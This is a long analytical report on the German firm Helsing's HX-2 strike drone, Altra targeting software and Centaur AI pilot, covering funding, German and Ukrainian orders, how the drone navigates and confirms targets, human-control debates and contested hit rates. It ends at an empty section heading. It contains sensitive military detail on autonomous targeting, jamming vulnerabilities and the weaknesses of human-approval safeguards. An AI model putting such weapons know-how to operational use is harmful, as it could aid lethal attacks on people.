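# Helsing's HX-2 strike drone, Altra software and Centaur AI pilot

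## Helsing, its investors and its customers

Helsing is a German defence technology company based in Munich. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in March 2021. Reil trained as a computational biologist and had earlier started a computer-games company, Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry, and Köhler is a machine-learning engineer. At first the company sold software for analysing battlefield data, some of it for other manufacturers' weapons. In 2024 it also became a drone maker, part of what Coulter (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed*, described as an aggressive move into hardware. It has since agreed to buy the light-aircraft maker Grob Aircraft and begun work on an uncrewed combat jet. Helsing pledges to sell only to democratic governments.

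Helsing's HX-2 is a strike drone, known in the military as a loitering munition. It is an unmanned aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area and then destroys itself on its target. It weighs 12 kilograms, takes off from a catapult and, according to Helsing, reaches targets up to 100 kilometres away. Altra is reconnaissance-strike software that identifies targets in data from drones and other sensors and assigns weapons to them. Centaur is an AI agent that pilots a fighter aircraft. In 2025 it flew a Saab Gripen E in mock combat. An older drone, the HF-1, is simpler than the HX-2 and has a plywood fuselage. Helsing's Ukrainian partner Terminal Autonomy builds it, and it runs Helsing's software.

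Helsing sells both drones largely on their resistance to jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone's satellite navigation or its link to the operator. Many drones navigate by GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS) and get lost when they lose the signal. Helsing puts enough software on board for the drone to carry on without it. A drone that can recognise targets by itself raises the question of who decides to attack. Armies usually insist on a human in the loop, meaning that a weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, describes this arrangement for the HX-2, in which the drone searches and a human operator decides whether to authorise the strike.

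### The investors

Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, has backed Helsing since its first year. His investment vehicle, Prima Materia, led the first funding round, which raised €100 million in November 2021. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst led the next two rounds, which raised €209 million in September 2023 and €450 million in July 2024, the second at a valuation of about €5 billion. At that point Prima Materia was the largest shareholder with around 17%, ahead of General Catalyst with about 12% and Saab with about 5%. Prima Materia led again in June 2025, when Helsing raised €600 million at a valuation of €12 billion.

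Saab makes the Gripen and ran the Centaur test flights with Helsing. It also owns 5% of Helsing, so a Saab manager who praises Centaur is praising the product of a company Saab partly owns. Saab invested €75 million under a strategic agreement in 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. If that sum bought the whole 5%, it valued Helsing at about €1.5 billion, and the June 2025 round made the stake worth roughly eight times as much on paper, provided the new shares did not dilute it.

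Helsing's largest round came on 13 July 2026 and raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. Dragoneer, an American growth investor, and Lightspeed Venture Partners, an existing shareholder, led it. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and the Canadian pension fund CPP Investments also took part. Großwald (2026), a European defence news service, called it the largest defence-technology round in European history and noted that it was 50% larger than the $1.2 billion under discussion in May. Helsing (2026) said in its statement on the round that it "remains predominantly European-owned", but gave no percentages. Ek and Tom Enders, a former chief executive of Airbus, co-chair the board.

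The latest rise in Helsing's valuation looks bigger than it was because the earlier figure was in euros and the new one is in dollars. At about $1.18 to the euro, the 2025 valuation of €12 billion was roughly $14 billion. The new valuation also includes the $1.8 billion in cash that investors had just paid in.

### The orders

Ukraine and Germany are the main customers for the drones, and the German government pays for both.

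| Customer and date | What | Money | State of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2024 | 4,000 HF-1 | Germany pays | Helsing reported about half delivered by mid-2025 |
| Ukraine, February 2025 | 6,000 HX-2 | Germany pays; at first an unnamed donor | Production under way since 2025 |
| German army, April 2025 | HX-2s for troop tests | Sum not announced | Tests began in 2025 |
| German army, February 2026 | HX-2 framework contract | About €268 million at first, ceiling €1 billion | Series purchases wait on qualification |
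| German government, reported 2026 | Software and test architecture for combat aircraft | €580 million | Reported as an intention to award |

Published accounts often confuse the orders in the first two rows. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine orders 6,000 loitering munitions from Germany's Helsing* (2025) gave the earlier order as 4,000 HX-2s, citing a company spokesperson. But Helsing (2025) announced on 13 February 2025 that the order for 6,000 HX-2s followed one for 4,000 HF-1s, which it was then delivering with Ukrainian industry. According to the Odessa Journal, Simon Brünjes, Helsing's vice-president of sales, later told reporters that the company had delivered 1,950 HF-1s and still owed 2,050. That total of 4,000 confirms that the earlier order was for HF-1s. Ukraine's two orders therefore come to 10,000 drones, of which 6,000 are HX-2s.

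In February 2025 Helsing would say only that an international donor was paying for the HX-2 order and would announce itself later. By July 2026 DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) had named the German government as the source of the money for the thousands of HX-2s going to Ukraine. Germany's supply of the HF-1 was public earlier. *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that a January 2025 update to Berlin's list of military aid included 600 of them. In early 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on further HX-2 orders after setbacks at the front, but Helsing disputed this.

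Germany's own purchases began with a trial. On 17 April 2025 the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, announced two contracts for "a large number" of loitering munitions, which combat troops would test and report on before the leadership decided whether to buy more. Helsing confirmed in July that the HX-2 was among them (Fiorenza, 2025, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*).

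The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, made the larger decision on 25 February 2026. Its agenda, *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), lists two framework contracts for the series procurement of medium-range loitering munitions, each worth more than €25 million. The agenda doesn't include the companies or prices, so the sums come from the press. Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) put the first instalment at €268 million each for Helsing and for Stark Defence, a Berlin competitor whose drone is called Virtus. Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, gave about €536 million for the two together. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted in favour. The Greens and the Left criticised the deal, mainly because the American investor Peter Thiel holds shares in Stark, an objection that did not concern Helsing.

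The defence ministry had wanted to be able to spend more. Before the vote, procurement documents allowed for up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). The committee cut both to €1 billion because lawmakers feared "billions in de facto budget commitments" over many years without parliamentary control. Accounts differ on what the €1 billion includes. Defense News described it as options on top of the first €268 million. Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) described it as a cap on each contract, above which the ministry needs a new vote, and DroneXL, relying on Reuters, also treated it as a cap. A cap is more likely, since two contracts at €1 billion each match the €2 billion total that DroneXL reported.

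The approval came with several other conditions. The framework runs for seven years, and the ministry must report to parliament on its spending. An innovation clause obliges the companies to supply their latest technology. The government can cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests. Lawmakers wanted these safeguards because the army was testing the weapons and training soldiers on them at the same time, which is faster but riskier than the usual sequence. The army wants the drones for its new armoured brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

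The approved €268 million is therefore not yet a firm series order, because the committee allows series purchases only once a drone has qualified. As of 19 November 2026, firm German orders covered only the munitions the army needs for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which cites the German defence site hartpunkt. By then the HX-2 had passed its live-warhead tests, one stage of qualification, and the procurement office was planning first deliveries before the end of the year.

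The number of drones in the first instalment is less certain. DroneXL reported several thousand from each company. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gave about 4,300 HX-2s for some €270 million, but the 4,300 figure comes from that outlet alone. These figures imply roughly €63,000 per drone, though the aircraft itself would cost less if the contract also pays for launchers, ground stations or training.

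Unlike the HX-2 order, the €580 million contract in the table is for software. Politico Europe reported in 2026 that the German government intended to have Helsing develop the core software and test architecture for a combat-aircraft programme called Combat Fighter System Nucleus. If Berlin signs it, the contract will be worth more than twice the first instalment for the HX-2.

### The factories

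Helsing builds the HX-2 itself, at a plant in southern Germany that it calls Resilience Factory 1. In February 2025 it announced that the plant was complete and had an initial capacity of more than 1,000 HX-2s a month. Five months later Brünjes told Fiorenza and other journalists that the plant could make 450 a month and that Helsing could raise this to 1,000. A second plant, still being planned, would bring the total to 2,500 a month. Helsing keeps some of its production sites secret for fear of Russian sabotage.

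Helsing would need six months to build the 6,000 drones in the Ukrainian order at 1,000 a month, and more than thirteen months at 450. The February figure probably describes what the factory could produce with more staff and machines, although Helsing presented it as the capacity of a factory already in operation.

Brünjes also estimated that Germany should own 120,000 HX-2s, enough to last the 60 days that industry would need to raise production after a war began, or 200,000 to allow for attacks on the depots. The assumptions are his own, and he was selling the drone. His estimate implies that the army would use 2,000 drones a day, so the 4,300 that Großwald reported would last a little over two days.

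Helsing has talked of similar factories across Europe, so that governments can produce on their own soil. In December 2024 a spokesperson told Janes that its plan for mass production in Britain could yield tens of thousands of drones a year. Helsing has already closed a plant for underwater drones in the British city of Plymouth, after losing a Royal Navy contract to a competitor.

### Arguments about the money

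Some artists on Spotify were the first to object. When Ek's investment became public in 2021, they called for a boycott because they did not want streaming income to fund military technology. The June 2025 funding round set off a second wave of objections. The money came from Prima Materia, Ek's own investment vehicle, and not from Spotify, so the artists object to how Ek uses a fortune that their music helped to build. Helsing's founders defend the business as deterrence. Announcing the 6,000 HX-2s, Köhler said that affordable weapons in large numbers deter adversaries and protect democracies. That argument may persuade people who worry about Russia, but it does not answer artists who want no part in making weapons.

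The dispute over the HF-1 is about value for public money. In April 2025 Bloomberg News reported complaints from former employees, investors and military experts that Helsing's drones were overpriced and its software unreliable. The prices at issue are €16,700 for an HF-1 and about €2,200 for another drone said to be similar, a difference of about €58 million across 4,000 drones.

Whether that is an overcharge depends on how similar the two drones are. Ukrainian companies made the HF-1's airframe, while Helsing developed the electronics and the AI, and Helsing told Janes that the Ukrainian government had certified the drone as resistant to GPS jamming. If the cheaper drone lacks such equipment, it is unfair to compare the two only by their plywood airframes. If jamming resistance adds few hits, the buyer has paid more than seven times the price for little benefit. The price per destroyed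 target, unlike the price per drone, could settle the question, but calculating it requires hit rates from the front.

Scherf has said that Helsing makes no profit on the HX-2 in Ukraine. This is the company's own account of its margins, and it concerns only the newer drone, so it does not answer the complaint about the HF-1. Selling at cost in Ukraine could also make commercial sense, because the company can use the drone's combat record and soldiers' complaints about it when selling to other customers.

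Reil has warned of a bubble in defence technology. Armin Papperger, the chief executive of the arms maker Rheinmetall, said in September 2025 that military drones could become the sector's "biggest bubble", though Rheinmetall was then developing a rival to the HX-2. Helsing's investors are paying for products that do not exist yet, including the combat jet, which Helsing hopes to fly in 2027 and bring into service around 2029. At the exchange rate of early 2026, the $18 billion valuation is about fifteen times the most that the German army can spend on the HX-2 without another vote in parliament.

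## How the HX-2 and Altra work, and what the operator decides

Almost all public information about how the HX-2 works comes from Helsing's website, press statements and briefings for journalists. Ukrainian soldiers who fly the drone have added a few details and disagree with the company on some points.

### The aircraft

The HX-2 has large X-shaped wings towards the front and four smaller fins at the tail, with an electric motor and propeller at the tip of each fin. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, which reprints a report by hartpunkt, compares the layout to that of the Lancet, a Russian strike drone. Helsing wants to beat the Lancet on performance and price. The front wings give the HX-2 its range. Brünjes, Helsing's sales chief, said the X shape also allows sharper manoeuvres than the HF-1 can fly.

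The payload accounts for 4 of the drone's 12 kilograms, according to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*. Helsing's website gives a top speed of 220 km/h, which the drone reaches in its final approach. When the drone was new, Heise's *Swarm formation* and Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* gave higher figures of 250 km/h and a 4.5-kilogram payload. New Atlas reported 220 km/h at the same time, so a later design change probably doesn't explain the difference.

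Soldiers can launch the HX-2 by catapult or with compressed air from reusable boxes mounted on combat vehicles. Helsing is also developing a portable launcher, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, another hartpunkt report.

### One mission, step by step

Helsing uses the name Altra for software both on the ground and on board the drone. *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* lists separate components for the ground station, reconnaissance, strike drones and artillery. Open interfaces let armies connect guns, mortars and drones from other manufacturers.

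A mission starts when a reconnaissance drone or a spotter on the ground finds a target, such as a tank. Altra adds it to a shared picture of targets on the operators' screens and handheld devices, and suggests a weapon, which may be a gun instead of a drone. If the operator chooses an HX-2, the drone receives a target report. Köhler told journalists that the report consists of coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position. The operator then orders the launch.

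From that point the HX-2 flies without a pilot at the controls. It goes to the area, searches for an object that fits the description and reports what it finds. The operator checks that this is the intended target and confirms it, and the drone then attacks by itself. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Black also told DW that once he confirms the target, the drone continues on its own.

The operator of an HX-2 decides when to launch and what to hit but does not steer. Most drones in the war in Ukraine still need a pilot for the whole flight, so the HX-2 takes less work to operate.

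Published accounts describe the operator's role in two ways. Calibre Defence reported a "human-in-the-loop". UAS Vision reported that Helsing sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", which usually means the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. The sequence Köhler described is stricter, because the drone waits for confirmation. The difference matters most when the radio link fails, because a drone that needs approval will not attack, while one that goes ahead unless stopped will.

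### What the on-board software needs

Without GNSS, the HX-2 finds its position by using a downward-facing camera to pick out hundreds of terrain features, which the software compares with a digital map stored on the drone. Jamming cannot disturb this directly because it uses no radio signal. Helsing says the method works in daylight and in limited visibility, but low cloud can hide the ground altogether, and snow or heavy shelling can make it look different from the map. Open water and large uniform fields offer few features to compare. On the mission that a DW reporter watched, the crew gave up after the sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating.

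Automatic target recognition detects objects in the camera picture and sorts them into classes such as tanks or trucks. According to Calibre Defence, the software also takes an object's context into account. Recognition depends on a clear view and on training pictures that resemble conditions at the front. Black pointed out that the HX-2 cannot tell whether a target is already destroyed. A burnt-out tank may still look like a tank, so the army could waste a drone on a wreck if no person checks the target.

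It is unclear how much Ukraine uses this function. In July 2025 Brünjes, Helsing's head of sales, told Fiorenza and other journalists that Ukraine would not use it, to avoid mistakenly hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. A year later Black described the HX-2 as able to identify targets independently. Ukraine may have changed its policy, or Brünjes may have meant only that Ukraine would not let the software pick targets without a person confirming them.

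Terminal guidance takes over once the operator has confirmed the target. The software tracks the target in the camera picture and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the ground station breaks. Links often break at this stage even without jamming, because hills and buildings block the signal to a low-flying drone. The software needs an unbroken view of the target and must track the right object from the start.

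Köhler said that the last three seconds decide whether the drone hits. At 220 km/h it covers about 180 metres in that time. The wind near the ground differs from the wind higher up, the target may be moving, and the drone has no time to recover from a mistake. He said that calibrating such a system takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights. Helsing has used up about 30 drones a week in testing for some two years, or roughly 3,000 in total. It can't repeat that for every new version of the software, so it builds simulations from the flight data and does much of the training in them.

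### Swarms and the tenfold claim

When it unveiled the HX-2, Helsing (2024) said several could form a swarm under a single operator. Systematic, a Danish maker of military command software, describes swarming as drones communicating and synchronising with each other during a mission. This is harder than launching several drones one after another. Helsing says an operator using Altra can time the drones to arrive together and change the plan while they are in the air.

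Helsing and Systematic announced a partnership in September 2025 to connect Altra with SitaWare, Systematic's command software. Rozouvan (2025) describes the intended routine in *DSEI 2025*. Altra generates a plan for the swarm, and small teams prepare and launch the drones. During the flight, software on the drones analyses their sensor data, and SitaWare passes the results up the chain of command. Scherf said the aim was "less operators and more drones".

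SitaWare handles the staff work around a strike. It compiles target lists, writes plans and orders, assigns strike weapons and shows where friendly and enemy forces are, according to Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025). It also keeps aircraft and drones out of each other's way, which becomes harder as their numbers grow. The products involved are SitaWare Headquarters and the decision-support tool SitaWare Insight, according to DSEI Gateway's *DSEI UK 2025* (2025). Helsing and Systematic were already working together on Project ASGARD, a British programme to improve the army's targeting and strikes, and Scherf said a couple of other countries also used the two systems together.

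Maxwell Adams, Helsing's director of product management, claims that this makes missions ten times faster than when a single operator flies a single drone and reviews the pictures after the mission. That is a slow baseline. Black's crew already flies towards targets that reconnaissance drone pilots point out, so part of the gain is possible without Altra or SitaWare. Adams gave Rozouvan no trial results to support the number. Helsing also calls Altra a "10x force multiplier" on its product page but does not explain what it multiplies by ten.

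Using fewer operators per drone is also still only a plan. The crew that DW visited had four people for one HX-2: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an electrician. A swarm would change that ratio, but it would also leave less time for each decision. If six drones reach their targets within the same minute and one operator has to confirm all six, the operator has an average of ten seconds per decision. Staggering the arrivals would allow more time but give up the simultaneous attack that Helsing advertises.

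### The claim of full human control

Scherf said at the launch that the HX-2 provides autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". For that to be true, a person must approve every target and know enough to judge it, and the drone must then hit what the person approved.

Accounts of an ordinary mission agree that a person approves the target. This is hard to reconcile with Helsing's other main claim, that the drone resists jamming. Company material described the drone as "immune to electronic warfare", and Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, took this to mean that it could still search for, identify and attack targets after losing contact with its operator. But an operator cannot confirm a target once the link is lost, so the drone must either wait for confirmation, in which case the jammer has stopped the attack, or attack without it, which makes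 the order to launch the last human decision.

The operator could instead approve a particular target before launch, using pictures from a reconnaissance drone, and the HX-2 would only have to find it again. A human would still approve the target, but the picture would be out of date when the drone arrived. A flight to its maximum range of 100 kilometres takes at least 27 minutes, long enough for a tank to leave or for civilians to arrive. Helsing did not explain in its launch statement what the drone does if it loses the link before confirmation. Black said that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

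According to Calibre Defence's account of the July 2025 briefing, it would also be technically feasible for Helsing to remove the approval step and let the AI decide whether to attack. The company leaves that decision to people for ethical reasons, and Western armed forces ask for the same. The safeguard is therefore a policy that lasts as long as Helsing and its customers want it. A country facing heavy jamming and a shortage of operators would have a strong reason to ask for a version without it.

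It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the operator knows enough to judge. By the time the operator confirms a target, software has already sorted the reconnaissance pictures, suggested a weapon and labelled an object as a match. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially when tired or in a hurry. According to Heise, critics complain that AI has long undermined human agency in such decisions.

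Scherf rejects this. "We do not build autonomous killer machines", he said in an interview summarised by osna.fm, adding that no machine in Helsing's system makes any decision. He said the AI automates reconnaissance and spares soldiers from going through footage frame by frame. This is a fair answer to the charge that the HX-2 selects and kills by itself, but a weaker answer to concerns about the operator's judgement. An operator who no longer looks through the footage depends on the software to show what matters, including any sign that the target is civilian.

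The operator's training and the time available therefore matter as much as a confirm button. Bode and Watts (2023), two researchers on autonomous weapons, argued before the HX-2 existed that loitering munitions were setting problematic precedents for human control, and called for legally binding rules. In a longer report, they recommended sharing details of operators' training where appropriate. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, treats human control as a norm that is still taking shape. If so, what armies accept from weapons like the HX-2 will help determine how much control people later consider enough.

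The drone must also hit what the operator approved. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator confirms a target when the HX-2 is 5 kilometres away, and the link then fails. At 220 km/h the drone needs about 82 seconds to arrive, and nobody can recall it. In that time a truck moving at 50 km/h covers more than a kilometre, and someone on foot can walk about 100 metres. Terminal guidance may follow the truck, but it won't stop the attack if the soldiers surrender or the truck stops beside a bus. If the operator confirms at 1 kilometre, the drone arrives in about 16 seconds, but the link is more likely to fail before the operator can confirm.

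If the link is working, the operator can probably still intervene, since Adams listed taking control of a drone among the ground station's functions. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in work with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that autonomy generally puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. The 82 seconds are an example of the distance in time.

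Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and a shell lands where the gunners aimed even if the target has gone, whereas the HX-2 follows the object that a person chose. This is a good reason to prefer the HX-2 to unguided artillery against a moving vehicle. But tracking software can lose one object and pick up another, which a shell cannot do. The comparison also covers only the time after confirmation, so it does not justify a drone that searches for targets after losing its link, the possibility that worries researchers most. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that armies usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that the weapons appear able to use force without it.

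### The German government and international rules

In January 2025, the German government answered questions from the far-right party AfD about Helsing's drones. The reply, in the Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025), concerned the HF-1s of the first Ukrainian order. The government did not regard them as fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons entirely beyond human control, and it made Ukraine responsible for using them lawfully. When the AfD asked whether anyone could abort an attack once it had begun, the government declined to answer because the information would expose Ukrainian capabilities. The question also matters for the HX-2, since Helsing said in 2025 that both drones used the same software.

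A second reply, in the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. Germany wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for those with autonomous functions. By this scheme, the HX-2 belongs to the second group. It might still belong there without the confirmation step, because a person would still launch it and describe the target. A ban limited to weapons entirely beyond human control would therefore not cover much of what worries Bode and Watts.

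The AfD also asked whether the army requires manufacturers such as Helsing to disclose their source code. The government replied only that its contracts include provisions for key technologies. Access to the code would help the army check for itself that the drone cannot attack without approval.

Shortly before parliament approved the purchase, Tobias Pflüger, writing for the anti-militarist research group IMI (2026), objected that Germany was about to buy the drones without ethical criteria for their use. Such criteria had been central to the German debate on armed drones in 2020 and 2021, but he complained that by 2026 the public argument was mostly about whether the HX-2 worked.

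International law has no specific rule on the approval step. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

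## The HX-2 at the front and in army trials

Published success rates for the HX-2 range from 36% to 100%. Much of the gap comes from where people flew the drone and which failures they counted. An HX-2 can fail to leave its catapult, lose its way, lose its video link or miss the target, and rates measured from take-off exclude launch failures.

### The HF-1 in Ukraine

The first Helsing drone Ukraine used was the HF-1. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* quotes Brünjes as saying that Ukrainian forces had used "several hundred" of the 1,950 delivered by July 2025. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting on an internal presentation at the German defence ministry four months later. According to the presentation, roughly 40% of the approximately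 2,000 HF-1s delivered by then were still in Ukraine's inventory. That would mean about 800 were in stock and 1,200 had been used or lost.

The large stock fits the earlier complaints about the HF-1, but it doesn't prove that soldiers avoided the drone, since armies keep reserves and some of the HF-1s may have arrived only recently. Helsing and Ukraine were also converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2, so Ukraine will probably receive far fewer than 4,000 HF-1s. Helsing told Bloomberg that the contract had provided for this switch from the beginning, according to the Kyiv Post.

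The most favourable account of the HF-1 comes from Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of a Ukrainian unit that DW visited near Pokrovsk in 2026. He said the drone did poorly at first, that Helsing improved it in response to soldiers' feedback, and that it has since hit more than 50% of its targets in that part of the front. Espreso notes that most drones had effective hit rates as low as 10% early in the war, so 50% would be a good result. However, Karpyuk did not say how many flights his figure covered or whether it included failed launches.

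### The leaked presentation

Fiorenza reported that the HX-2 was in Ukraine for qualification in July 2025 and that Brünjes expected it to pass within weeks. On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg published a much less encouraging account, based on the German presentation dated 20 November 2025 and interviews with five people in Germany and Ukraine.

Ukraine's 14th Regiment, which specialises in drones, had tested the HX-2 at the front. According to the presentation, only 25% of the drones launched successfully. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that three also said jamming near the front cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. Ukraine was holding off on further orders, and Germany did not plan to pay for more until Ukraine showed interest.

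Bloomberg's 25% figure measures how often the drone launched successfully, not how often it hit its target. It reflects the catapult, the motor and the connection to the ground station, and has little to do with the AI. Helsing can probably fix a catapult faster than software that mistakes one vehicle for another, but a drone that fails to launch is as useless to its crew as one that misses. The figure came without the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether it is based on four attempts or 100.

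More damaging to Helsing's sales case, the presentation found that neither the HF-1 nor the HX-2 had all the components needed for terminal guidance, midcourse guidance (steering on the way to the target area) and visual target acquisition, though both should have had these functions. The tests therefore cannot show how well the complete software performs, but they show that in autumn 2025 soldiers at the front were flying HX-2s without some of the functions Helsing had been advertising since December 2024.

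UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues* reports that the document was compiled by a group under General Günter Schneider, who had taken over the ministry's armed forces department in October, and that his name was on the title page. A ministry spokeswoman said that the leadership had neither reviewed nor approved it. It was therefore not the ministry's official verdict on the drone. But in the published accounts she did not say the numbers were wrong. She said tests exist so that companies can try their systems under different conditions. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment on classified information.

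Helsing said the same day that it did not know of the presentation, and it disputed the high rate of failed launches. A spokesperson called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified", according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. Helsing (2026) wrote that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted more than 1,000 for combat missions. It added that Ukraine had approved the drone for use at the front and listed it in a central ordering system.

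Helsing and Bloomberg may both be right about demand, because a regiment can ask for 1,000 drones while the government holds off on ordering them. The Defense Post wrote that the Ukrainian army had placed orders for more than 1,000, but Helsing's statement mentions only requests. Helsing is the only source for those requests, but if the testers did ask for that many, it is strong evidence in the drone's favour, because they had seen the failed launches themselves.

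### Five hits in fourteen missions

Die Welt then reported that the HX-2 had hit its target in five cases out of 14, or 35.7%, citing a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Politico saw the same numbers in internal ministry information, according to ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), which reprints Politico's article. The two reports almost certainly rely on the same 14 missions, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

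Both accounts blame the drone, rather than Russian defences, for most of the failures. The video was unstable, the drone had trouble acquiring targets and its sensors were inflexible. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* explains that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly close to a target to identify it and lost drones doing so. Helsing, by contrast, describes a mission in which the software finds the target and the operator only confirms it.

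Defence24 also blames Russian jamming for the low hit rate, which contradicts the other two accounts. The causes are hard to separate because a crew that loses its video feed can't always tell whether the radio is weak or jammed.

The five hits and the 25% launch rate cannot come from the same set of attempts, because if only a quarter of 14 drones had taken off, just three or four would have flown. Either the 14 missions include only drones that got into the air, or the figures come from different tests. In the first case, fewer than 36% of all HX-2s brought to the launch site hit something.

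Fourteen missions are also very few. If each mission had the same chance of success, five hits in 14 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 65% for the true hit rate. Helsing itself told Politico that it had flown only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the company's description of the first hit rate as "encouraging". Officials and company representatives also argued that the results came from an earlier configuration of the drone. Politico could not establish whether the 4,350 HX-2s in the German tender were the same version.

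According to Helsing's statements that winter, it was supplying Ukraine with "several hundred drones per month" as of 19 January, while the total number of HX-2s flown at the front was still in the low double digits. The company did not specify which model it was delivering, so many of the drones may have been HF-1s. Alternatively, HX-2s may have been piling up in depots while Helsing worked on the faults.

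### One crew near Pokrovsk

In March 2026 a DW reporter watched a crew prepare an HX-2 for a flight of several dozen kilometres into the Russian-occupied part of the Donetsk region. The crew had chosen the day based on the forecast for wind, rain and cloud. The motor did not start when the order to launch came. The drone had failed to connect to the ground station, which Karpyuk said happens occasionally with this type. The second attempt worked, but the pilot, Black, had to abandon the mission when the sky clouded over.

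The crew hit a truck on its next mission, in better weather. The reporter had left by then, but the soldiers showed a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike.

A visit like this shows what can go wrong and why, which a percentage on a slide does not, but it doesn't show how often the catapult and motor fail. It might be once in three launches or once in thirty. The army had also approved the crew and the day that the reporter saw. The soldiers had found other shortcomings that they were discussing with Helsing in a support chat but did not want to make public.

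The crew thought well of the drone despite the bad luck that day. Black said that the HX-2's speed and agility make it harder to shoot down, although he considers it vulnerable to jamming. Karpyuk wanted to keep using it and said the Russians have nothing comparable. These soldiers have no obvious reason to flatter the manufacturer, though they depend on it for repairs and updates.

### From a few flights to thousands

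Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment of its performance in war. The company was still adapting the drone to conditions there, especially Russia's constantly changing jamming. Helsing did not answer when DW asked at the end of April for the current hit rate.

DW published this on 3 July 2026. sUAS News' *Helsing Expands U.S. Market* (2026) reproduces a press release from less than two weeks later, in which Helsing announced a factory in West Virginia, called the HX-2 "combat-proven" and said thousands were successfully deployed at the front. The two statements are compatible only if "deployed" means that Ukrainian units have the drones, not that they have flown them. Helsing was more cautious when a journalist asked about hit rates than when it addressed American customers.

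By October 2026, a defence industry source claimed that Ukraine's forces had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 since October 2025 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). The source spoke of "our end-users", which suggests someone at Helsing or close to it. Helsing put the total in the low double digits around the end of January, so nearly all of these missions must have taken place after that. Two thousand missions between February and mid-October would be about 55 a week, which is plausible if Helsing was supplying several hundred drones a month.

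Other reports also suggest that Ukraine was using the drone more. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes*, a photograph from February 2026 shows Russian soldiers holding the remains of an HX-2, and a Russian Telegram channel complained of strikes on repair crews behind the front. The Russians had no interest in advertising a German drone, so this is good evidence that some HX-2s were getting through, but it doesn't show how many failed.

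Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets, much higher than the 36% success rate in the winter reports. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises the film in which they said this, made by the state-owned UNITED24 Media. UNITED24 presents Ukraine's war effort to foreign audiences and was unlikely to show a donated weapon failing. The soldiers' figure also excludes drones that failed to launch. At the 25% launch rate of the 2025 tests, only 20% of the drones brought to the front would have hit a target. If Helsing has since raised the launch rate to 90%, the result would be 72%.

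Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence publication, noted that the claims in Rozouvan's article are hard to verify independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026). According to the same article, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American loitering munition, in the three summer months of 2026. Even several thousand HX-2 missions a year would be a minor part of Ukraine's strikes at this range.

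### Hit rates on the test range

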